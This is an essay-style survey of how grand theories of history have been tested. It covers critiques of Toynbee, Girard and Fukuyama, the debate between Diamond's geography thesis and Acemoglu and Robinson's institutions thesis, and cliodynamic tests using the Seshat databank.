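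Toynbee's defenders mostly value him for something other than his laws. Kumar (2014), in *The Return of Civilization—and of Arnold Toynbee?*, makes a cautious case for reading him again as an imaginative analyst of civilisations. Kumar notes that the historian Felipe Fernández-Armesto, though rather rude about Toynbee, essentially uses a framework of challenge and response in his own book on civilisations and nature. It is reasonably useful to ask what challenges a society faced and how it responded.

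### Girard: copied desire and the scapegoat

Girard began as a literary critic, and an appreciation of him in The New York Review of Books compares him to Heinrich Schliemann, who found Troy by assuming that Homer's poems contained some historical truth. Girard likewise thought great novels contained the truth about desire, and from there he went on to explain violence, religion and the origin of all human culture.

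Joshua Landy, in *Deceit, Desire, and the Literature Professor* (2012), divides the theory into four stages. First, people want things only because someone else wanted them first. Second, people who want the same thing become rivals, and this rivalry causes all violence. Third, early communities stopped the spread of violence by uniting to kill a more or less random victim. Every society began with such a murder, which its myths conceal and its rituals repeat. Fourth, the Gospels revealed that the victim was innocent, so scapegoating no longer works, and people must either imitate Christ or face unchecked violence.

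A theory with so many universal claims is easy to contradict. Landy's best counterexample to the first stage is pica, a disorder in which people crave things like paint or candle wax. They are usually ashamed of the craving and hide it, so they can hardly have copied it from one another. Another counterexample is a woman in Victorian England who desires women and has never heard of any other woman who does. Landy adds that most of us have many possible models who want different things. If one of three brothers joins a left-wing party and another joins a right-wing one, a Girardian can name a model for whichever party the third joins, but cannot explain why he copied that brother and not the other.

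Landy objects to the second stage with the example of two men beside a lake on a hot day. One decides to swim and the other copies him, but they do not fight, because the lake has room for both. Copied desire leads to conflict only when the desired thing is scarce, and scarcity can lead to conflict without any copying, as it did during the French food crisis of 1709–10, when people fought over grain because they were hungry. Thomas Hobbes had already said in 1651 that two men become enemies if they desire the same thing and cannot both have it, without assuming that either had copied the other.

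Girardians can answer some of this. Girard distinguished desires from appetites such as hunger, which he accepted as innate. He also held that we become rivals only with models close to us. Don Quixote copies the knights in his books but never becomes their rival, because they belong to another world. Landy's swimmers are close, but a Girardian could say that a lake is a poor example because people can share it, unlike a throne or a spouse.

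Distinguishing desire from appetite saves the first stage but undermines the second, as Landy saw. If hunger is an appetite, people who kill for food are not acting on copied desire, and some violence has another source. The point about sharing concedes that scarcity matters. Gruenler, in *The Promise of Mimetic Theory as an Interdisciplinary Paradigm for Christian Scholars*, gives a more moderate account in which other people's desires shape how we meet our needs, and rivalry is the main cause of violence. This theory differs from Girard's and might be true, but someone would have to show that rivalry over copied desires causes more violence than fear, revenge or plain scarcity.

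Landy answers the defence that Girard was only exaggerating by saying that "the exaggeration is the theory", because everyone already knew that people sometimes want what their neighbours have. I don't dispute that Girard's fame rests on the exaggeration, but Landy's answer is too dismissive of the moderate claim.

Experiments can test how far people copy one another's desires. In 2012, the neuroscientist Maël Lebreton and colleagues found that people rated objects as more desirable after watching someone else reach for them. Such results support the moderate claim but not the universal one.

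The founding murder is harder to test, because it would have happened before anyone could record it. Girard's evidence comes from myths, including some that contain no innocent victim. The story of Oedipus presents him as guilty of killing his father and marrying his mother, and never calls him a scapegoat. "Far from disproving my theory, this silence confirms it," Girard wrote, since a community that had killed an innocent man would hide the fact. But he also counted as support stories that openly describe an innocent victim, such as those in the Bible. Landy adds a myth told by the Venda of southern Africa, in which a woman disappears during a drought and the drought ends. Girard concluded that a crowd had really killed someone. If a myth supports the theory whether it describes a murder, hides one or contains none, myths cannot be evidence for it.

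Girard sometimes accepted this. Landy quotes him as saying that the theory as a whole "cannot be subjected to empirical verification or falsification", although elsewhere he called it scientific. Gifford, in *René Girard and Mimetic Theory*, a sympathetic overview, describes it as a system of "hermeneutical and heuristic thinking", meaning a way of interpreting things and finding questions to ask. On that reading, a few counterexamples don't count against the theory, but it also gives no reason to believe that every society began with a killing.

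The fourth stage does have consequences that we can check. Girard wrote that after the Gospels no new myths could cover up persecution. Yet during the Black Death, Christians across Europe accused Jews of poisoning wells and massacred them. Girard opened *The Scapegoat* (1982) with a French poem that repeats the accusation. He argued that such stories are failed myths, because their authors demonise the victims but never go on to worship them, and because modern readers see through the charge at once. The difference he noticed is real, but those modern readers came six centuries after the massacres. If the Gospels can take any length of time to expose a persecution, it is hard to tell whether they have that effect at all.

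Girard became much gloomier in his last major book, *Battling to the End* (2007), where he expected violence to escalate without limit. Church Life Journal's *The Revelation Failed* describes how most Girardians were surprised when he declared that the revelation had failed and that "it has not been heard". His earlier theory had allowed for both outcomes, so he could change his forecast without revising the theory.

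### Fukuyama: growth and recognition

Fukuyama's first mechanism starts with science, which accumulates and gives an advantage to any state that uses it. States that fall behind risk defeat in war, and their citizens see richer neighbours, so governments everywhere adopt similar technology, schools and markets. The second mechanism is the struggle for recognition, an idea he took from Hegel. Aristocracies and dictatorships give recognition to a few, while liberal democracy gives it to everyone equally. As people become richer and better educated, they demand equal recognition.

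He drew several conclusions from this that critics often treat as one. The first is that no other system of government can now rival liberal democracy's claim to be the right one for all societies. Another is that, in the long run, more and more countries will move towards it. Neither implies that a particular country will be democratic in a particular year.

A coup is therefore no evidence against Fukuyama's claim about ideals, but a rival system that people in many countries considered better in principle would be. Communism was such a rival in 1950. It is unclear whether one exists today, because China's government presents its system as suited to China, and few foreigners who admire its railways want to live under its censorship. In a 2014 essay, Fukuyama named Chinese capitalism and Islamist theocracy as the obvious candidates and thought neither came close.

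The claim about the long run has fared worse. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg asks several thousand experts to rate countries on elections, courts, press freedom and similar matters. Its Democracy Report for 2025 counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. About 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies, and 45 countries were becoming more autocratic while 19 were becoming more democratic. The institute's 2026 report found that democracy was still declining.

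These figures depend partly on disputed judgements. India accounts for nearly a fifth of the world's population, and V-Dem has classified it as an autocracy since 2017, which many Indians dispute. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed much less decline than expert ratings did. Also, 56 of the 91 autocracies held multiparty elections of some kind. Fukuyama can fairly say that dictators who stage elections are acknowledging the appeal of the democratic ideal. But they may also have learned that elections help them stay in power, in which case the ideal can keep its prestige for centuries without changing how they govern.

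A twenty-year trend cannot refute a claim about the direction of history, just as the democratic gains of the previous twenty years could not establish it. A fairer test is whether Fukuyama's two mechanisms have worked where they should. Taiwan fits his theory, since it grew rich under a dictatorship and held its first direct presidential election in 1996, four years after his book. China so far does not, because its income per head has grown more than tenfold since 1989 and its government has become more repressive in the past decade. Hungary poses a different problem, because it already had prosperity, elections and membership of the European Union when its government began to weaken the courts and the press. V-Dem reclassified it as an autocracy in 2020. The two mechanisms explain why people would want democracy, but not why voters who have it would put it at risk.

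Fukuyama came to agree that democracies could clearly go backwards, and said in a 2017 interview that twenty-five years earlier he had had no theory of how. *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) had already supplied part of one. It gives a large role to competent and impartial government, which elections do not create and which powerful groups can capture. In *Identity* (2018) he argued that the desire for recognition also drives nationalism and religious politics, when people want respect for their group more than equality with everyone else.

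Fukuyama partly anticipated this second idea in the 1992 book. He warned that some people want to be recognised as superior, and hoped that business and sport would absorb their ambitions. One of his examples was the property developer Donald Trump. But if the same desire can produce democracy or undermine it, the theory needs a general rule for when it does each, and Fukuyama has not given one.

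Fukuyama made his most important concession in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), where he wrote that the one criticism of his thesis he could not refute was that history cannot end unless science does. He was thinking of biotechnology, which might change the human nature on which his argument rests. Popper had similarly argued that we cannot predict the course of history because it depends on the growth of knowledge, which we cannot predict.

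In 2022, as Russia's army failed to take Kyiv and China locked down whole cities against Covid, Fukuyama argued that the weaknesses of strongman rule had become plain again: dictators get bad information, and nobody can stop them from acting on it. He added that progress was neither linear nor inevitable. His theory is now a serious argument about why liberal democracy tends to outperform its rivals, but it doesn't predict when or whether liberal democracy will prevail.

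### How the theories changed

All four theories lost their universal claims first. Cohen gave up explaining religion and culture in general, and Fukuyama no longer expects every retreat from democracy to be temporary. Girard said he had found the only cause of violence, but his followers call it the main one. Toynbee also added a second model, taken from China, and Fukuyama added the quality of government. Defenders of all four theories reinterpreted awkward cases, claiming for example that the Inca Empire had already broken down and that Oedipus was really innocent.

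Some of these changes were improvements. Cohen's restricted theory makes fewer and clearer claims than his original one, and Fukuyama's work on the state led him to ask new questions about Denmark, Nigeria and the United States. Reclassifying the Incas led to nothing new. The revisions have a poor record by Lakatos's criterion of predicting new facts. Plekhanov's warning about Russia comes closest to a success, but it followed from the original theory.

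The modest ideas that survive are mostly true. Technology affects who owns what, hardship sometimes makes people try harder, people copy one another's wants, and prosperous citizens often ask for a say in government. Landy would call this obvious, which is unfair to Marx at least, since earlier historians paid much less attention to how people produced their food and clothing, and Jared Diamond's later work on geography reflects the same broad interest in material conditions.

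These four cases don't show that grand theories usually fail. Drawing a general law from four chosen failures would repeat the mistake that Geyl found in Toynbee. All four theories are famous, so they attracted critics who are good at finding faults, and they come from fields where controlled tests are rare. Someone in 1858 could have collected four failed theories of the history of life and concluded that no single mechanism could explain how species adapt to their surroundings, a year before Darwin published one that did. To estimate how often such theories fail, a researcher would have to list them by a rule fixed in advance, include the obscure and the successful, and score what each had claimed.

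## Comparing continents and countries: geography and institutions

Researchers cannot rerun history, so they compare places where it went differently. Mill's ideal comparison was between two cases alike in every respect but one, so that any difference in outcome must come from it. North and South Korea come close. They shared a language and, for most of a thousand years, a government, so few people doubt that the systems set up after 1945 explain most of the gap between their incomes today.

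Most comparisons involve too few cases and too many differences. Eurasia and the Americas differ in size, shape, climate, wild species and when people first arrived, and any of these might help explain why Europeans conquered the Americas and not the other way round. Adding more continents hardly helps. Suppose a researcher ranks Eurasia, Africa, the Americas and Australia on forty features that have nothing to do with power. Eurasia will come first on about ten by chance, and each will look like a cause of its dominance.

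Researchers can get more cases by dividing continents into smaller units, test the steps of a theory one at a time, or look for an accident of history that changed one factor but not the others. They have used all three methods to test two well-known theories, Jared Diamond's about geography and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's about institutions.

### Diamond's chain of causes

Diamond, an American geographer, asked in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) why Eurasians colonised other continents. His answer starts with the fact that Eurasia had more wild plants and large animals that people could domesticate. *Geography is not destiny* (Chira, Gray and Botero, 2024) reports that Eurasians domesticated 13 species of large animals and South Americans only one, the llama or alpaca. Farming fed dense, settled populations, which could support rulers, soldiers, craftsmen and scribes. People who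 lived close to their herds also caught the animals' diseases and gradually became less vulnerable to them. When Francisco Pizarro marched into Peru in 1532, he had steel and horses, and smallpox had probably already killed the Inca emperor and set off a war over the succession.

Diamond also argued that crops, animals and inventions spread faster across Eurasia because it is longest from east to west, while Africa and the Americas are longest from north to south. Places on the same latitude have the same day length and often a similar climate, so a crop from one has a good chance of growing in another. In the Americas, writing never spread from Mesoamerica to South America. Native Americans also domesticated chili peppers and lima beans more than once, which Diamond took as a sign that crops spread slowly there.

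All these causes are geographical, but they work through different mechanisms, and the argument for one can fail even if the others hold. The theory also explains differences between continents much better than differences within them. To explain why Europe rather than China built overseas empires, Diamond had to add that Europe's indented coastline kept it divided into competing states.

### Genes, languages and technology

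Population geneticists have tested the axis link indirectly. Ramachandran and Rosenberg (2011), in *A Test of the Influence of Continental Axes of Orientation on Patterns*, reasoned that if migrants carried technology with them, obstacles to migration should also have left traces in people's genes. They compared 678 genetic markers in 39 Eurasian and 29 Native American populations. Their main measure of genetic difference, F<sub>ST</sub>, is zero when two populations have the same gene frequencies and increases as they diverge. The table gives their estimates of how fast F<sub>ST</sub> increases with distance.

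| Increase in F<sub>ST</sub> per 1,000 km | East–west | North–south |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasia | 0.0038 | 0.0007 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Americas | 0.0039 | 0.0049 |

Ramachandran and Rosenberg mainly compared the long axes of the two landmasses. A kilometre from north to south in the Americas adds about 30 per cent more genetic difference than a kilometre from east to west in Eurasia, as Diamond's theory predicts. The result depends somewhat on the sample. When they left out three populations from each landmass, the two estimates clearly differed in only 61 per cent of the possible combinations.

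The Eurasian row fits Diamond's theory poorly. If changes in climate make north–south movement difficult everywhere, genetic differences in Eurasia should grow faster from north to south than from east to west, but they hardly grow from north to south at all. Ramachandran and Rosenberg suggest that a denser sample might have shown more of an effect. The Himalayas may also help explain the result, since the largest differences in Eurasia were between East Asians and everyone else.

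*Anisotropic isolation by distance* (Jay, Sjödin and colleagues, 2013) found similarly mixed results in genome-wide data. The main direction of genetic difference was north–south in Europe and Africa, which fits Diamond's argument, but east–west in Asia. The study found no main direction in the Americas, though it had data from only nine populations there.

Genetic differences may also reflect events that have little to do with the axes. People reached the Americas late, and Ramachandran and Rosenberg accept that the differences there could date from the isolation of small founding groups. Discover Magazine suggests that farming may have reshaped the genetic map of Eurasia over the last 10,000 years. If so, Native American populations might differ more from one another only because large-scale replacement of one people by another had not gone as far in the Americas.

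Because there are so few continents to compare, political scientists compared countries instead. Laitin, Moortgat and Robinson (2012), in *Geographic axes and the persistence of cultural diversity*, expected migrants who moved east or west to merge with people who lived much as they did, so that some languages would die out. Migrants who moved north or south would meet people with skills suited to a different climate, and both languages would be more likely to survive. Countries that are long from north to south should therefore have kept more of their indigenous languages.

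They found this across 147 countries, after allowing for distance from the equator, mountains and the age of each country. The effect is modest. A news report reposted on a Greek blog as *Πως η γεωγραφία διαμορφώνει πολιτισμικά πρότυπα* (2012) ("How geography shapes cultural patterns") gives the example of Peru, which is about twice as tall as it is wide. The model predicts that Peru will have kept 5 per cent more of its languages than Angola, which is roughly square.

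To rule out the possibility that wide countries simply tried harder to impose a national language, Laitin and his co-authors created 538 artificial countries by joining real ones to their neighbours. The relationship still held. They also found a stronger effect where outsiders had drawn the borders (quoted in Opalo (2018), *Sierra Leone is the roundest country in the world (Zimbabwe is third)*), which makes it less likely that the languages shaped the borders. But the artificial countries overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 538 independent cases would. The historian John McNeill objected that language is a poor stand-in for culture, and that most countries are too small or too close to round for their shape to matter.

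Marginal Revolution's *Evidence for the Continental Axis Hypothesis* (2019) points out that the studies of genes and languages are about the movement of people. In *Did technology transfer more rapidly East–West than North–South?*, Bologna Pavlik and Young (2019) looked at technology itself, using estimates of which technologies people in each present-day country's territory had adopted in ancient and early modern times. A country's level of technology was generally more closely related to the levels of its eastern and western neighbours than to those of its northern and southern ones. The difference was not statistically significant in every estimate, but they called the overall evidence "compelling". Their study is at least the most direct support for Diamond among these.

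### Is Eurasia really more uniform?

Diamond's axis argument claims that culture spreads more easily between similar environments and that Eurasia has more similar environments along the routes that mattered. Chira and colleagues tested the two claims separately.

For the first, they used a database of 1,094 traditional societies on the mainland of each continent and paired each society with its 100 nearest neighbours. They recorded whether each pair shared a trait, such as their main source of food or their marriage rules. They also measured how much temperature and aridity differed between the two homelands and along the easiest route between them. The statistical models allowed for the possibility that two societies shared a trait because they had common ancestors or because both had copied it from other neighbours.

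Across 54 traits, societies with bigger environmental differences between them were mostly less likely to share a trait, as Diamond had assumed. The difficulty of travel mattered more than climate. Crops are Diamond's central example, but societies in places with different temperatures were no less likely to share a main crop. This may be because farmers can adapt crops, or the land around them, to new conditions.

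To test the second claim, Chira and colleagues studied 16 regions where people had independently domesticated plants or animals. They measured the barriers between societies in each region and both their 100 nearest neighbours and the 100 nearest societies at least 2,500 km away. The Eurasian regions did not consistently have lower barriers than the others, either in the modern climate or in reconstructions of the climate 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. The Fertile Crescent, from which farming spread to Europe, had higher barriers than many other regions on some measures, because it is a well-watered area surrounded by deserts.

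This is strong evidence against the idea that all of Eurasia was an easy corridor, but weaker evidence about the routes that crops took. The researchers averaged the barriers to 100 neighbours regardless of direction, but a crop needs only one good route. Wheat could spread along the Mediterranean even though Arabia was dry. The researchers also measured temperature, rainfall and terrain but not day length, which controls when many plants flower.

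The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Technology can spread more easily along east–west routes than north–south ones in most places, even if Eurasia's east–west routes cross unusually bad deserts and mountains. Bologna Pavlik and Young's results support the general effect of direction, while Chira and her co-authors cast doubt on Eurasia's special advantage. Direction can also matter for reasons other than climate, such as the location of seas, grasslands and empires.

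Diamond's theory would survive without the axis link, though in a weaker form. Chira and her co-authors describe his arguments about domesticable species and disease as among his least controversial, and their tests do not affect either argument. But he would lose much of his explanation for why a technology invented in one part of Eurasia spread to the rest.

### Settler mortality and institutions

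Geography cannot explain why the two Koreas, with similar land and climate, have such different incomes. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson attributed such differences to institutions. "Inclusive" institutions protect most people's property and let them take part in politics and business, which gives them reason to invest and innovate. "Extractive" institutions let a small group take what others produce. The book opens in Nogales, a town divided by the border between Mexico and the United States, where people on the American side are much richer.

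It is easy to show that rich countries have better institutions, but this could be because rich countries can afford good courts. To separate cause from effect, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, used the death rates of early European colonists. As Acemoglu and colleagues explain, the argument has several steps:

1. Where Europeans died in large numbers, they could not settle.
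2. Where they could not settle, they were more likely to set up institutions for extracting wealth.
3. Those institutions lasted after independence.
4. Present institutions affect present income.

The death rate of soldiers in 1800 cannot be a result of a country's income today, so it can serve as an "instrument", something that shifts institutions for reasons unrelated to present wealth. The calculation is a simple ratio:

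Effect of institutions = difference in income ÷ difference in institutions

Both differences are between colonies with low and high mortality. Suppose the low-mortality colonies score 10 points higher on an index of income and 2 points higher on a scale of how safe property is from seizure. Dividing 10 by 2 gives an estimated effect of 5 points of income for each point of safety. Acemoglu and his co-authors' actual estimate implied that if Nigeria had institutions as good as Chile's, its income would eventually be about seven times as high.

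The method works only if early mortality affects present income solely through institutions. If malaria still makes people poorer and accounts for 4 of the 10 points, institutions account for only 6, and each point of safety is worth 3. Acemoglu and his co-authors replied that the diseases that killed Europeans were much less deadly to local adults, who had acquired some immunity. Edward Glaeser and three other economists pointed out in 2004 that settlers brought their education as well as their laws. Mortality affected both, so economists cannot use it to determine which of them mattered.

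### The dispute over the mortality data

The economist David Albouy re-examined the historical sources in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development: An Investigation of the Settler Mortality Data*. He reported that 36 of the 64 countries in the sample had been assigned mortality rates from other countries, typically on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The rates also came from very different groups, including labourers, bishops and soldiers, and the soldiers were often on campaign. Soldiers on campaign die faster than soldiers in barracks, so mixing the two can make one colony look more dangerous than another when it was not. Albouy thought the mixture favoured the hypothesis being tested.

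After he corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions was no longer robust, and the estimates often had infinite confidence intervals. This can happen because the ratio divides by the difference in institutions. If that difference might be only 0.1 points instead of 2, each point of safety could add 100 points of income. If it might be zero, the possible effect has no upper limit.

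Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, replied that Albouy wanted to discard all the data from Latin America and much of the data from Africa, almost 60 per cent of the sample. They thought this was unwarranted because there is a good deal of specific information about how Europeans fared in those places. They also thought he had classified campaigns inconsistently. In an earlier version of the reply, they addressed the concern that a few extremely high death rates were driving the result, and found that limiting the influence of those rates made the relationship stronger.

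Neither side has a decisive argument. Albouy showed that the estimate depends on many doubtful judgments about old records. Because it loses its precision without the borrowed figures, it cannot support a claim as exact as a sevenfold increase. But borrowing a figure from a neighbouring country with the same diseases is defensible, and discarding more than half of a small sample would weaken almost any result.

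Even if the data are right, the method does little to show which institutions matter. DeLong, in *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk*, complains of "the absence of a structural model", meaning an explicit account of how the causes produce the result. Secure property, fair courts, elections and low corruption tend to go together, so an estimate for one of them may measure the effect of another.

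Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for their work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. The prize reflects how much research their method inspired, but it does not settle what the mortality figures can prove.

### Diamond and Sachs against a single cause

Diamond reviewed *Why Nations Fail* in The New York Review of Books in 2012. He agreed that institutions matter and guessed that they might explain half of the differences in national prosperity. But he thought the book neglected tropical disease, poor soils and the cost of transport in landlocked countries. He also asked why some countries had developed good institutions, and suggested that a long history of farming and centralised government was part of the answer.

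The development economist Jeffrey Sachs made a similar complaint in Foreign Affairs the same year. He added that technology can spread to countries with authoritarian governments, as it did to South Korea under military rule and later to China. Acemoglu and Robinson allow for this by saying that growth under extractive institutions is possible but will not last. Like Fukuyama's answer about setbacks, this one is weak because it sets no deadline. South Korea became a democracy in 1987 and kept growing, which fits their theory, but China's growth has lasted more than four decades.

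Acemoglu and Robinson had a good argument against a purely geographical theory. In 2002, they and Simon Johnson showed that among former European colonies, the places that were richest in 1500 tend to be relatively poor today. Mexico and Peru had large cities then, while the future United States and Canada had few. Geography hardly changed in those five centuries, so it cannot by itself explain the reversal. But the same geography can have different effects as technology changes. Coal was of little use before steam engines, and a heavy soil may be worthless until farmers have the right plough.

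They also found that once they controlled for institutions, countries in Africa or near the equator were no poorer than others. This would be strong evidence against Sachs if geography affected income only directly. But if a bad disease environment led to bad institutions, which kept a country poor, controlling for institutions would hide that part of geography's effect. The settler-mortality argument itself assumes that disease shaped institutions, which affected income.

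The two theories are therefore easier to combine than the debate suggests. Geography could have determined where Europeans settled, and institutions could have determined what happened afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson could still say that institutions are the part that people can change, which is a good reason for a government to concentrate on them but does not make them the only cause. Diamond's guess of one half is also hard to check, because causes that interact may not have separate shares.

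### More theories than countries can test

Many other explanations of growth have nothing to do with geography or political institutions. Economists have tested them by collecting figures for about a hundred countries and using regression to estimate how growth varies with each proposed cause. In a 2005 survey, Steven Durlauf, Paul Johnson and Jonathan Temple counted more than 140 variables that researchers had tried, representing 43 theories. Most of the variables had been statistically significant in at least one study.

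A regression on a hundred countries cannot estimate the effects of 140 variables at once, because it would have more unknowns than cases. Researchers have to choose which variables to include, and there are about 10<sup>42</sup> possible combinations. Someone who tries enough of them will find one in which a favourite variable looks important.

Leaving variables out can also mislead an honest researcher. Suppose that a one-point improvement in either institutions or geography adds 1 point to growth, and that countries one point better on either tend to be half a point better on the other. A researcher who includes only institutions will find an effect of 1 + (1 × 0.5), or 1.5, because the estimate includes part of geography's effect. A researcher who includes only geography will also find 1.5. Each could publish a strong result and conclude that the other's theory was unnecessary.

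Economists have tried to deal with this by averaging over many possible regressions instead of choosing one. In 2004, Xavier Sala-i-Martin, Gernot Doppelhofer and Ronald Miller did this for 67 variables in 88 countries and found that 18 had a fairly robust relationship with growth. Primary schooling, the price of investment goods and a country's initial income were among the strongest. Averaging doesn't show that these variables cause growth, and the 18 overlap, but the result gives little support to explanations that rely on a single variable.

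William Brock and Durlauf called the underlying problem the "open-endedness" of growth theories, meaning that one theory can be true without making another false. If secure property encourages investment, malaria may still keep workers at home, and better schools may still raise output. In a dispute over whether the sun goes round the earth, by contrast, evidence for one answer is evidence against the other.

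Because single-factor theories are open-ended, Sachs cannot show that institutions are unimportant by showing that malaria harms economies. But for the same reason, no amount of evidence that institutions matter can establish that they are the only important cause, or even the main one. Acemoglu and Robinson would also need evidence that disease, schooling and the other candidates have only small effects, and a sample of a hundred countries is seldom large enough to provide it.

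## Tests with large historical databases

Researchers who need more cases than today's countries provide can look for them in the past. A region with five thousand years of farming gives them fifty centuries to compare. They also know the order of events, so they can check whether a supposed cause came before its effect. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, named this kind of work cliodynamics in 2003. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) explains that practitioners write theories of history as mathematical models, test them on data from many societies and revise the ones that fit badly.

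### How Seshat turns evidence into numbers

The field's main shared source of data is Seshat, a databank of coded facts about past societies. Its compilers divided the world into ten regions and picked, in each, one area where centralised societies arose early, one where they arose late and one in between (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018, *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*). For each area they listed the independent political units, or polities, that controlled it at hundred-year intervals, from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900. Choosing cases by a rule partly answers Pieter Geyl's objection that Toynbee had picked the civilisations that suited his law.

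Research assistants answer many questions about each polity, and historians and archaeologists check the answers. Many of the questions are yes-or-no, such as whether a polity had full-time bureaucrats. The answer is yes only if some officials did nothing but administration, so a chief who handled disputes or a priest who kept accounts does not count. Researchers then combine the answers into broader measures. One measure of how specialised a government was uses eleven questions on topics such as soldiers, judges and law codes, so a polity with six of the eleven features scores about 0.55 out of 1.

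The evidence is often vague, disputed or missing, so researchers make twenty copies of the data. If two experts disagree, each expert's answer goes into about half of the copies. They fill each gap with a value estimated from similar polities, and vary it at random from copy to copy. A result that holds across the copies does not depend on any single guess. But about 3,700 of the 21,000 entries in the 2018 data were blank. If poorly documented polities differed from well-documented ones in ways that can't be inferred from the other answers, the estimates will be wrong in every copy.

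### One dimension, many possible causes

In 2018 Turchin and colleagues used data on 414 polities to test whether different aspects of social complexity vary together. They combined 51 variables into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, government, writing and money. All nine were correlated with one another, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.88. The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of measures on which the polities differ most. That combination captured 77 per cent of the variation.

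They also tested whether the pattern held everywhere. They left out one world region at a time, worked out how the measures were related in the other nine, and used those relationships to predict each measure in the missing region from that region's other measures. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average. The typical score was 0.91 for North America, 0.53 for Europe and only 0.08 for Southeast Asia, which had eight polities to predict. Despite the low scores in some regions, this is good evidence against the view that every society is too peculiar to compare with others.

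It is not evidence for a single cause. If nine measures all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first dimension captures this share of the variation:

Share = (1 + 8*r*) ÷ 9

With a correlation of 0.74, one dimension accounts for 77 per cent of the variation, whatever produced the correlation. Large populations may need more officials, or better officials may make conquest easier. Trade might encourage both, or all of these might reinforce one another. Children's height, weight and shoe size also vary mostly along one dimension, but this does not mean that growth has a single cause.

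The number of dimensions also depends on what researchers decide to measure. Turchin and his co-authors mention that the Aranda in Australia have extremely complicated marriage rules, which their measures do not count. *Reply to Tosh et al* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2018) said that a second dimension found by an earlier researcher captured differences in mobility and livelihood between farmers and foragers, not complexity of organisation. That definition of complexity is reasonable, but the single dimension is then partly a result of it. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) found that 271 societies from a version of Seshat fell into two broad types, with five smaller groups inside them.

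### Testing what came first

To look for causes, researchers have to use the dates. A lagged regression predicts what a society is like in one century from what it was like a century earlier. A very simple version is:

Size next century = *a* + *b* × size now + *c* × weapons now

The term *b* × size now allows for the fact that large states tend to stay large. If *c* is greater than zero, of two equally large states, the one with better weapons now will tend to be larger a century later. Researchers can also test whether size now predicts weapons a century later. If weapons predict size but not the reverse, it is unlikely that large states simply develop better weapons. If each predicts the other, they may reinforce each other.

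This is better than comparing size and weapons in the same century, but one thing can come before another without causing it, as a barometer falls before a storm. If something unmeasured improved weapons quickly and enlarged states slowly, weapons would predict growth even if they had no effect on it.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, applied this method to 373 societies in 35 areas. They tried to predict the scale of a society, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. Each of 17 possible causes could be in or out of the equation, which allows 2<sup>17</sup>, or 131,072, combinations. They tested more than 100,000 of these. The table groups the causes by the kind of theory they represent.

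| Kind of theory | What stood for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Crop yields; years since farming became common | Both in the best equation for all three outcomes |
| The state solves shared problems | Public works, irrigation, cities, markets, money, writing and records | No consistent effect |
| Growth in size forces reorganisation | Population; territory | No consistent effect |
| Conflict within society | Social classes; levels of hierarchy; grain as the main crop | No consistent effect |
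| Religion | Moralising gods; human sacrifice | No consistent effect |
| Conflict between societies | Variety of weapons and armour; iron and cavalry | Both in the best equation for all three outcomes |

Iron and cavalry had the clearest effect. Crop yields were also statistically significant for all three outcomes. The number of years of farming was not significant for specialised government, and the variety of weapons and armour was not significant for scale.

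Turchin and colleagues ranked the equations by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises every extra term. Lower scores are better. If the statistical assumptions hold, a gap of 10 points corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of the better equation, and a gap of 23 points to odds of about 100,000 to 1. Equations that combined agriculture with public works, markets and similar variables scored 23 to 63 points worse than those that combined it with war.

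Their equation for scale shows how the causes work together:

Scale next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

Scale is a logarithm, so a scale of 5 means a polity of about 100,000 people and 6 means about a million. The variable for iron and cavalry is 0 if a society has neither and 2 if it has both. Acquiring both therefore adds 0.32 to scale in the next century, which makes a polity about twice as large as it would otherwise have been. The gain carries over into later centuries until the negative squared term stops the growth.

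Suppose people in an area have farmed for 4,000 years and get yields of one tonne per hectare. With these rounded coefficients, the area's polities would settle at about 50,000 people without iron and cavalry and at just over a million with them. In the four centuries after gaining both, they would grow about two-thirds of the way from the smaller size to the larger on the logarithmic scale. In the major parts of Eurasia, the first very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry.

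### A defeat for one cause or a success for two?

These results contradict theories that explain the growth of states by farming alone. Turchin and his co-authors looked at 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BC. In 23 per cent of them, no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres arose before 1500. War alone isn't enough either, because adding agriculture to an equation that already includes military technology improves its predictions.

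But the results count almost as strongly against the view that the growth of states had dozens of important causes. Four variables, representing two kinds of cause, did better than any combination that relied on markets, class or religion. Turchin and his co-authors call this an "unexpectedly simple web of causation". The result supports bold simplification but not a totalising theory, because the equations were not meant to explain art, law or belief.

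The best equations account for 89 to 92 per cent of the variation, but the figure is this high partly because most societies resemble what they were a century before. Without the terms for a society's own past, it falls to 58 to 71 per cent. The equations also predicted each world region well when the researchers fitted them to the other nine. But apart from a few forecasts, such as Turchin's 2010 warning of political unrest, cliodynamicists have mostly tested their models on history they already knew.

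A theory can also fail such a test because the database measures its proposed cause poorly. The measure of weapons and armour combines 46 questions, while the measure of class has only three values: no classes, two classes, or three or more. Marx thought that struggle between classes changes societies, and the number of classes is a poor measure of how hard they are fighting. The result is therefore weak evidence against Marx, but it is stronger evidence against theories based on public works and administration, because the Seshat team put about as much effort into measuring those as into measuring war.

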